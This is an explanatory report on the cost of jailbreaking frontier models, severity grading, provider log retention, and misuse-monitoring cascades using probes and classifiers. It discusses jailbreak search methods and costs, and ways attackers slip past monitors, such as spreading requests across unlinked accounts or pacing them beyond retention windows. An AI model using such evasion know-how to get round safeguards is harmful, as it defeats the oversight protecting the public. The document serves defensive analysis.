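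Anthropic then put a less restrictive version online for a week in February 2025 and challenged the public to get past eight levels of questions. It estimated that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The institute's figures measure how long a skilled team took to succeed, while Anthropic's measure the total effort of a crowd, whether or not anyone succeeded. Dividing Anthropic's 3,000 hours by the institute's seven therefore doesn't show that one safeguard was over 400 times as strong as the other. The 3,000 hours also come to about 16 per person, and many participants probably repeated each other's failures. A single expert who worked for 3,000 hours could learn from each failure and build better tools.

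Expert estimates of how long it takes to break today's best-defended models differ widely. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave, head of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, say that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The UK institute's figure for GPT-5.5 is six hours. The gap may reflect different tools, domains or definitions of success, which is a good reason to report all three along with the hours.

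### Testing the same attacks on four models

FAR.AI tried to make the comparison fairer by running the same attacks on four providers' models in June and July 2026. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

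The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used a three-stage filter, applied separately to each model and domain:

1. Each attack is tried on 8 requests and goes forward if it works on at least 4.
2. The survivors are tried on 24 other requests and go forward if they work on at least half.
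3. The remaining attacks are run on all 72 requests. An attack that works on at least 75% of them, or 54, counts as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage rarely discards a good attack. If requests are independent, an attack that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8 requests. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 19% chance of doing so, so the later stages still have to remove some weak attacks that pass the first.

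Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks produced 385 and 231, although there were only half as many to try. Neither method found any for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Grok 4.5, about three in four of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with one in 16 of the random ones, so someone with that expert's experience would hardly need to search.

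Biology was the best-defended domain, as in the UK institute's tests. No attack was universal for biology on any of the four models. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal biology jailbreaks on the previous Grok model, 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in every other domain, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Gleave says biology is better defended because developers started with it, made voluntary commitments about it, and found harmful requests easier to separate from harmless ones there.

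### Two different prices

FAR.AI publishes two kinds of dollar figure that are easy to confuse. One is the average amount the researchers spent per universal jailbreak found in a random search, which was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying these averages by the number of jailbreaks found gives total search costs of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. A jailbreak that works in several domains counts only once.

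The other figure is the expected cost of finding a first universal jailbreak in a chosen domain. It comes from a model of a budget-conscious attacker who tests each attack on a few requests, drops the weak ones and stops as soon as one works reliably.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
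| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The $24 price for Grok's cyber domain in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is an average per jailbreak found. The expected cost of finding the first one is $206. The announcement also overstates the study's result when it says that $58 was enough for an attack that pulled harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested", because the study found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

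The expected cost is the useful measure for an attacker who needs one working method, while the average cost is more useful to someone who wants many jailbreaks, such as a researcher collecting examples to train a classifier.

### How the formula works

In outline, the expected cost is the price of one attempt, times the number of attacks tried before one succeeds, times the number of tests each attack needs. A final factor corrects for near-duplicates. In symbols:

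Cost = *c* × [*k* + *s*(*m* − *k*)] × (*N*/*W*) × *g*

- *c* is the average price of one attempt, from the provider's charges for the text sent and received
- *k* is the number of quick screening tests, set at 8
- *m* is the number of tests needed to confirm that an attack is reliable, set at 103
- *s* is the average chance that an attack passes the screen
- *N* is the number of candidate attacks in the pool
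- *W* is the pool's total success weight, roughly the number of attacks that would pass both the screen and the confirmation
- *g* is the correction for near-duplicates, which is 1 if all the successful attacks are distinct

Suppose each test costs $0.05 (all the inputs here are invented). Every attack gets 8 screening tests, and the 5% that pass get another 95, so the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 tests. Trying one attack therefore costs about $0.64.

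If the pool has 1,000 attacks with a total success weight of 18, the attacker expects to try 1,000/18, or about 56, before finding one that works, which costs about $35. Multiplying by 2 to correct for near-duplicates gives a final cost of about $71.

In this example, an attacker who ran all 103 tests on every candidate would spend about $570, compared with about $71 with screening. FAR.AI's estimates show a similar gap for Grok's chemical domain, where the cost rises from $102 to $719 without a screen. Better safeguards raise the cost mainly by reducing the success weight, *W*. If *W* fell from 18 to 1.8 and nothing else changed, the attacker would pay about $710 instead of $71.

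A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 requests as enough to distinguish an attack that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker attack and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting the stronger one. FAR.AI had only 72 requests per domain, so the confirming step describes what a hypothetical attacker would do, not tests that FAR.AI's researchers ran.

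Each attack adds its estimated chance of passing both tests to the success weight, with a discount for attacks that only just work. With FAR.AI's settings, an attack that succeeds on exactly 75% of requests counts as about a third of a success, and one that succeeds on 90% counts as almost a whole one.

To correct for near-duplicates, FAR.AI compares the ingredients of each pair of successful attacks. If two attacks use five different ingredients between them and share three, their overlap is 0.6. If 18 equally successful attacks were identical, the correction would be 18, and the cost would be the same as if the pool contained only one.

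This correction is debatable. An attacker who draws from the pool at random will find the first of 18 near-copies as quickly, on average, as the first of 18 unrelated attacks, although FAR.AI argues that a cluster of similar attacks is harder to find than many scattered ones. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for patching, because a provider that blocks one near-copy may block them all. Without the correction, the cost in the example stays at $35.

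FAR.AI also varied its settings to see how much the results changed. With different numbers of screening tests, the median cost across domains ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to about $3,300 for Gemini. Grok remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini and then the other two models. Raising the threshold for calling a jailbreak universal should make the cost rise, but it falls because a stricter threshold needs fewer confirming tests. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any particular dollar figure.

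### What zero successes can show

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the success weight was zero, and dividing by zero gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead reports a lower bound on the cost, using the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A success rate of 3/*n* would produce no successes in *n* trials only about 5% of the time, and the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded.

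For 1,000 random attacks, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.3%. FAR.AI puts the corresponding success weight, about 3, into its formula and gets $14,200. In the invented example, the same step would give a lower bound of only about $213, because each attempt costs little.

The bound depends on how many attacks the testers ran as well as on how strong the safeguards are. If they had run 2,000 attacks without success, the bound would have doubled, even though the model would have been the same. The bound also can't distinguish between models that withstood every attack. Grok's biology safeguards have the same $14,200 figure as Fable 5's, but one could be much stronger than the other.

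The figure is also an estimated average, so an attacker could succeed for less, although FAR.AI writes that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much. If three attacks in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of finding one in the first 10 tries. At that rate, roughly 300,000 of 100 million combinations would work.

The biggest limit is that FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they cost too much to run across the whole test set. FAR.AI says adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The $14,200 figure applies only to an attacker who draws from this pool and never changes an attack in response to what happens.

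FAR.AI ran both its random and its expert-built attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreaks, yet the UK institute had found one in six hours. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, that would cost $1,200, far less than $14,200. OpenAI updated its safeguards between the two tests, so the attacks may have faced different defences. Still, finding no jailbreaks with a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a skilled attacker who can adjust would also fail.

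### What the price leaves out

The dollar figures cover only the charges for using the models. The study assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. For anyone without it, according to the study, the figures show how hard each model's safeguards are to get past relative to the others, but not what an attack would actually cost. The announcement adds that they are not market prices. An attacker starting from nothing would have to collect the techniques, write software to combine them, and find a way to judge whether thousands of answers are useful.

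Labour could easily cost more than the requests. If a programmer took one week to set up the search at $50 an hour, the labour would cost $2,000, about ten times the expected cost for Grok's cyber domain. Searching another model after that would cost little more, so a criminal group could spread the initial expense over many targets, and someone who got the search tools from a friend would pay almost none of it.

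The figures also don't measure how good the answers are. FAR.AI checks that an answer is detailed and relevant, but not that it is correct. Gleave described conflicting findings on whether jailbreaks make models less capable. Researchers at ETH Zurich trained models to refuse mathematics questions and then jailbroke them, and accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Anthropic researchers found almost no loss in newer models. Gleave concluded that developers shouldn't count on jailbroken answers being bad.

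A universal jailbreak may also be more than an attacker needs. Gleave suggested that people may focus too much on universal jailbreaks, since a narrow one could reveal the single step someone is missing. Finding a separate jailbreak for each question is usually much harder, which he thought was enough to deter many attackers. But someone stuck on one question needs only one answer, and the expected cost of a universal jailbreak is a poor guide to the cost of getting it.

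### Grading severity

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks approaches the problem from the other end. It takes a jailbreak that somebody has reported and asks how dangerous it is in the hands of attackers. The scale has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
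- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same method works on. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known method into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work scores 0.

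The scores add up to a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if a narrow and unreliable method has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

Two of the axes concern attack cost, and they separate kinds of skill that a count of hours combines. A jailbreak might be hard for anyone but a language-model specialist to reproduce, yet still produce a working tool that a hacking novice can use. Another might be easy to copy but produce a mix of good and bad output that only an experienced hacker can sort out. Anthropic scores the capability gain lower in the second case because the attacker still has to supply the hacking expertise.

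If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the assessment ends and the jailbreak is graded CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have scored well above zero, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

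The hours or dollars spent on a jailbreak don't show how much it adds to what an attacker can already do. Somebody could spend 100 hours on a jailbreak that gets an assistant to find the Log4Shell vulnerability, which a free scanner can also find, while a jailbreak that takes 10 minutes to find could be critical if it unlocks a capability that no other tool offers.

Each grade therefore needs a date. Grades also depend on what counts as an attacker's existing tools. Anthropic's examples include scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". If those resources include a rival model that attackers can jailbreak for a few hundred dollars, weak safeguards at one company will lower the severity grades of jailbreaks at another. Assessors would have to agree on which tools count before they could compare grades.

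One drawback of adding the scores is that a public method that offers a little help and a secret method that offers a lot could get the same total, although they call for different responses. The factors probably multiply, since a powerful method does far more damage if thousands of people can find it than if nobody can. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism, so the scoring may change.

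The scale is also designed for cybersecurity and gives most weight to jailbreaks that help experts. For biological weapons, a jailbreak that brings a novice up to the level of an ordinary graduate could be more serious, and the top score for capability gain would need to be defined differently.

### Bans and the risk of arrest

No single measure covers everything an attacker spends. Expert hours and search costs show how hard a jailbreak is to find, but they are a poor guide to how useful the answers are. The severity scale is a better guide to usefulness, but it doesn't measure the time or money spent on the search.

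| Cost or benefit | Expert hours | Dollar cost of search | Severity grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour of the search | Counted | Left out | Partly, under discoverability |
| Building tools | Often left out | Left out | Not counted separately |
| Skill | Assumes an expert | Assumes FAR.AI's toolkit | Skill with language models affects two axes |
| Banned accounts | Left out | Left out | Left out |
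| Legal risk | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Value of the answers | Partly checked | Not measured beyond detail and relevance | Counted as capability gain |

How much a ban adds to the cost of an attack depends on how easily the attacker can get another account, and the time penalty that Clymer and colleagues add for each ban should reflect this. Gleave considers bans weak at present because people can buy access through resellers. He would require a minimum deposit, which would make each new account more expensive without requiring customers to prove who they are. If an attacker lost 20 accounts during a search, along with a $100 deposit on each, the search would cost $2,000 more.

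Legal risk is harder to express in dollars, but the search creates some of it. The $71 in the worked example pays for about 1,400 harmful requests. Even a monitor that caught one in 1,000 would have about a 75% chance of catching at least one of them, if its misses were independent and all the requests came from one account. An attacker who spread the requests over 50 accounts would send only 28 from each, and the provider would need some way to link the accounts.

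## What should a provider record, and what does recording cost its users?

To link 50 accounts to one attacker, a provider needs to keep records of all 50 long enough to compare them. The same records hold every lawful customer's questions, so anything that makes them more useful to an investigator also makes them more valuable to a thief or an opposing lawyer.

### What a useful record holds

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can hold prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. The company also collects account details, usage statistics and billing information. A full record of one exchange would include the following:

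- The request shows what the customer wanted. When the provider learns of a new jailbreak, it can search old requests to find out who has already used it.
- The response shows what the customer got. Without it, an investigator can't tell a refused attempt from a finished piece of ransomware.
- Classifier scores show how suspicious each exchange looked at the time, so reviewers know where to start.
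- Tool calls, the commands an assistant sends to other software, show what it did, for example which servers it tried to log in to. The provider can use them to warn victims.
- Times put the requests in order and let an investigator match them with a victim's own logs.
- Account and payment identifiers connect requests from different conversations, and sometimes from different accounts, to one customer.

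These items are most useful in combination. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Nobody could have recognized a plan from any one of these questions. A reviewer who saw all three, in order and from one account, might have looked more closely, although someone who enjoys target shooting could have asked them too.

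### Why the records must be linked

The earlier monitor has an independent 5% chance of flagging each harmful request. If the provider reviews any account with at least three flags, an attacker who sends 100 harmful requests from one account has about an 88% chance of coming under review. If the same attacker sends five requests from each of 20 accounts that the provider can't connect, the chance that any account reaches three flags is only about 2%, even though the provider has stored the same 100 requests.

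Brown and colleagues compared a monitor that judged requests one at a time with one that saw up to 30 of the most suspicious requests in a user's history. With Llama-3-70B, a downloadable model from Meta, as the monitor, the chance that it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one rose from 71% to 86%. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 76% to 79%. Both gains depend on the provider being able to link all of a user's requests, even across sessions.

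A business account often covers many people, who reach the assistant through that company's app. The provider may see only the company's account. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes profiles that the company can send about its customers, which contain no prompts or answers. If the company doesn't send them, the provider sees all its customers' activity under one account.

A monitor can link a user's requests with only a stable account number, not a name. The provider can store names and card details separately and look them up only when it has a reason, such as a ban or a police report. A thief who takes only the logs then learns less, though people often identify themselves in what they type.

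### What the providers keep

Anthropic's data retention terms are in *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses. The table lists these terms alongside those OpenAI and Google published for business customers in the second half of 2026.

| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content | Zero-retention contract |
|---|---|---|---|
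| Claude apps for consumers | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | Not offered |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | By agreement, with limits for the most capable models |
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs up to 30 days | Longer if the law or the protection of others requires it | With OpenAI's approval |
| Google Cloud's agent platform | Prompt logs up to 90 days | Authorized staff may assess it | Customers can request an opt-out from abuse logging |

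The 30-day figure for the Claude API dates from June 2026. By November, Anthropic's developer documentation described conversation content as "not retained by default" except for the most capable models, so ordinary API records may now be kept for less time.

The retention periods for abuse logs also don't cover everything a provider stores. Conversations that a developer stores with OpenAI's service stay there until the developer deletes them. Consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats agree to let it keep them for up to five years, but those copies are de-identified, so they would be of little use for tracing an attacker.

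OpenAI's consumer terms were similar to Anthropic's in 2025. OpenAI kept a ChatGPT chat until the user deleted it, then normally erased it within 30 days. Google kept Gemini app chats for 18 months by default, though users could change that period, and kept chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years.

### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

Under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer. It can still run classifiers on each request as it arrives, block the answer and act against the account. If it discovers a jailbreak, it can block the method from then on, but it has no stored requests to search for people who used it earlier.

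These contracts have exceptions. Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for up to two years even under such a contract. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material.

Some features store data too. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together, keeps data for 29 days. Google's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* lists a search feature that stores prompts and answers for 30 days. A business with a zero-retention contract can therefore lose part of its protection by turning on a feature that stores data.

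OpenAI's version of zero retention keeps customer content out of the abuse logs, but the company still has account, usage and billing data. It could notice a sudden jump in traffic, or one payment card behind several accounts, without reading any prompts. It also makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risk, it can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models and have people review what its classifiers flag. OpenAI gives written notice when it withdraws zero retention, which protects honest customers but also alerts dishonest ones.

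### New rules for the most capable models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period on every platform. It explains that some attacks, including repeated attempts to find a jailbreak, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, become visible only across many requests. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

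Many regulated businesses found the rule hard to accept. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold information that only certain people may see, and letting another company store it can mean changing contracts and notifying every client.

In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays on the customer's own computers, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds something, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the text. The customer can investigate the alert and can share the text to appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that the company had given few details about the system, including about how it would handle false positives. By November, OpenAI listed the system among its data controls.

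Anthropic then announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The company says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it worked on the design with more than 100 customers. The logs can stay in the customer's cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. Flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

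Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed the 30-day retention minimum as the default in November, including for the newer Fable 5.2. Until the new system is ready, eligible businesses can have zero retention on the Fable models for their internal applications. Real-time classifiers still check their traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it.

Both systems work well for a bank whose employee's password has been stolen, since the bank wants to catch the thief and knows what its employees normally do. They work much less well for a front company, because the company is itself the suspect, yet it receives the alert and holds the evidence. OpenAI would still have the alert's category and severity, which may be enough to close an account but give an outside investigator little to examine. Keeping dishonest companies out of these arrangements therefore depends heavily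 on eligibility checks.

Both systems need memory. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, as saying that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time. In his view, zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

### Looking at groups instead of people

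Anthropic also has a way to study conversations without having its staff read them. Tamkin and colleagues described the system in *Clio* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and summarizes what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
2. The software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
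3. A model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model arranges the groups under broader headings and checks the descriptions again for private details.

A reviewer might see the size and a short description of a group of conversations about debugging web applications, but not the conversations themselves. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew. Real conversations are messier, and there is no list of their correct topics to check the results against.

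Anthropic used Clio to uncover a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. The company closed the accounts. Clio also helped it find mistakes in its classifiers, which had missed some harmful content when users asked for translations.

Clio's minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides an attacker who works alone. Someone planning a biological weapon may be the only customer asking those questions, in which case Clio would drop the group or fold the requests into a larger one about ordinary biology. If the summarizing model fails to detect a cover story, the summary will repeat it. Clio is therefore poor at finding one dangerous person, though it is good for discovering kinds of misuse that nobody has built a classifier for. It also needs the original conversations, at least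 briefly, and Anthropic excluded customers with zero-retention agreements from its analysis.

### What users stand to lose

People tell assistants about illnesses, legal disputes and unreleased products, and many would object to a stranger reading any of it. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it keeps under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible organizations can get their own access logs, which gives them some way to check this, but most other users have to trust the company.

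Confidential work doesn't always require immediate deletion. Under Anthropic's arrangement for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a hospital can send patient information through the API with encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of zero retention. This suits hospitals with lawyers and a signed contract, but the arrangement excludes consumer apps, so it doesn't protect a patient who types their symptoms into one.

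Stored text can also leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, some with chat histories. Encrypting stored text under the customer's own keys protects against this better than a promise to be careful, because a thief who copies the files can't read them without the keys. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such technical guarantees are stronger than policy alone, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

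A court can override a deletion policy. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves on the free and most paid plans, as well as ordinary API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or zero-retention API customers. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but its objection was rejected.

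OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep those it had already set aside. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. The users in those conversations were not parties to the lawsuit. Providers ordinarily delete data quickly, but their written terms normally allow for such orders, so a 30-day deletion period applies only if no court decides otherwise.

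Europe's General Data Protection Regulation allows a provider to record personal data only if it needs the data, and to keep it only for as long as its purpose requires. Preventing abuse can be a legitimate purpose, but the provider has to weigh it against the user's interests. A score attached to a user's account is also personal data, so these obligations continue after the provider deletes the text. Keeping logs for thirty days is probably easier to justify than keeping flagged chats for two years if most of the flags are false.

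Recording may also deter lawful users from asking sensitive questions. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the revelations about US government surveillance in June 2013. This evidence is indirect because it concerns government surveillance and reading articles, rather than a company's abuse logs and conversations with an assistant. But the people most likely to hold back include those with good reasons to ask about drugs, weapons or abuse, and a provider can't tell from its logs which questions they decided not to ask.

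Providers mainly reply that judging requests separately misses serious misuse. Brown and colleagues' experiment supports this, although it used artificial user histories and the gain varied by model. The experiment doesn't show that 30 days is the right length of time to keep logs. The most useful evidence would be a count of real attacks that a provider caught only because it had kept the logs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes such a count in its case for monitoring across requests.

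### Three ways to keep records

A provider can keep everything briefly, keep only flagged exchanges for a long time, or keep only the scores.

| | Everything for 30 days | Flagged items for 2 years | Scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a newly discovered jailbreak | Yes, within the past 30 days | Only if a classifier flagged it at the time | No |
| Follow a project that lasts months | Only its latest month | Yes, where requests were flagged | Yes, as a pattern of scores |
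| Check whether a flag was right | Yes, until deletion | Yes, but often without the surrounding conversation | No |
| Exposure in a leak or lawsuit | Recent text from every user | Older text from a few users, most of them probably innocent | No text, but a lasting mark on the account |

In the earlier example of a million requests a day, keeping everything for 30 days means storing 30 million exchanges at any time. Keeping only the 1,080 exchanges flagged each day, for two years, means storing about 790,000, which is much better for most users. But about 730,000 of those, more than nine-tenths, would be harmless exchanges flagged by mistake.

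A different weakness of short retention is that the provider may never hold all of a slow attacker's requests at once. If an attacker sends 10 harmful requests a week for eight weeks, a 30-day window never contains more than about 43 of the 80. The provider can make up for this by keeping classifier scores after it deletes the text, but a score reflects only what the classifier could recognize when it scored the request. Anthropic's 2024 policy, *Data input controls and audit*, set a seven-year retention period for scores across all products. The company's 2026 terms apply that period only to flagged chats.

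As a compromise, a provider could keep only each user's 30 most suspicious requests, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does. This takes far less storage than a full history and lets the monitor consider requests made months apart. However, the provider would also keep 30 requests from each customer who has never done anything wrong, and these may well be the 30 that the customer would least like anyone to read.

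Under its published terms, Anthropic stores ordinary API content for a short time and flagged text and scores for a long time. The false positives in the long-term store are the easiest part to fix. If a person reviewed each flagged exchange within the first month and deleted the harmless ones, the store would shrink by more than 90%. However, this would mean having someone read about 1,000 harmless private exchanges every day.

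## How is misuse found in the records?

Very few of a provider's records show misuse, and people can read only a small share of the total. Providers usually narrow the records down with a monitoring cascade. A check that uses little compute scores all the traffic, a stronger model examines whatever the check flags, and people read what remains. The automated stages can run while the assistant is answering or later, on stored text.

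### Why one check is not enough

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of a provider's ten million conversations are misuse. The first check flags 99% of misuse (its recall) and 0.1% of harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). It will probably find all 10 cases, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 1,000 is right. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need more than 800 hours to check them all.

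A second model, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, then examines the flagged conversations.

| Stage | Conversations examined | Real cases flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 10,000,000 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Second model | 10,010 | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |

People now have about 109 conversations to read, which takes one person little more than a working day. About one in 12 is real misuse. The second model can be expensive because it runs on only 0.1% of the traffic. Even at 1,000 times the first check's cost per conversation, it only doubles the total bill. But it can't recover a case that the first check missed, so it makes sense to set the first check to flag too much.

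The table optimistically assumes that the two stages make independent errors. The first check mostly flags conversations that look dangerous, such as a lecturer's questions about ransomware, and these may well confuse the second model too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor for cyberattacks. The model wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests but 14% of harmless questions about security. If all 10,000 false flags in the example were harmless security questions, a second model with a 14% error rate would pass about 1,400 of them to the reviewers instead of 100.

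### Reading a model's activations

The first check must use very little computation. One way to do this is to reuse work the assistant has already done. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as long lists of numbers called activations, which it computes to choose the next token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The assistant computes them anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic.

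The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*<sub>*t*</sub> = *W* · *x*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. A standard function turns the score *z*<sub>*t*</sub> into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by training the probe on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless.

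In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate the computation saved by using probes instead of a separate classifier. For an assistant with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

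A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new assistant needs a new probe. Stored text doesn't include activations, so to apply a new probe to last month's records, the provider would have to run the assistant on them again.

Training is harder when the probe has to stop an answer partway through, because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probability for the shared opening towards 50%, although there is nothing harmful in it. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, avoid this by giving some positions in the text more weight than others during training:

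*w*<sub>*t*</sub> = e<sup>*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>/*τ*</sup> / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> e<sup>*z̄*<sub>*s*</sub>/*τ*</sup>

The score *z̄*<sub>*t*</sub> is the average over the latest 16 tokens, so one odd word can't set off an alarm by itself. The constant *τ*, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. If an answer had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, their weights would be about 0.2% and 99.8%. A harmless opening therefore hardly affects training, while training penalizes the probe heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless answer.

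The researchers tried the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It missed only about 1.4% of the attacks, performing almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the probe also flagged more harmless science requests. The attacks had been recorded earlier, so nobody was adjusting them to get past the probe.

### A probe followed by a classifier

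In Anthropic's original *Constitutional Classifiers* design, the output classifier judged an answer without seeing the request, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning was clear only from the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the two together. This made the system harder to attack but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to run the classifier less often.

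In Anthropic's final system, a probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the traffic, to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The combined score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it affect users. It would have refused 0.05% of requests.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
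|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The drop in cost is large and there is little reason to doubt it, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The tests also involved different protected models and, in part, different questions and rewards for testers.

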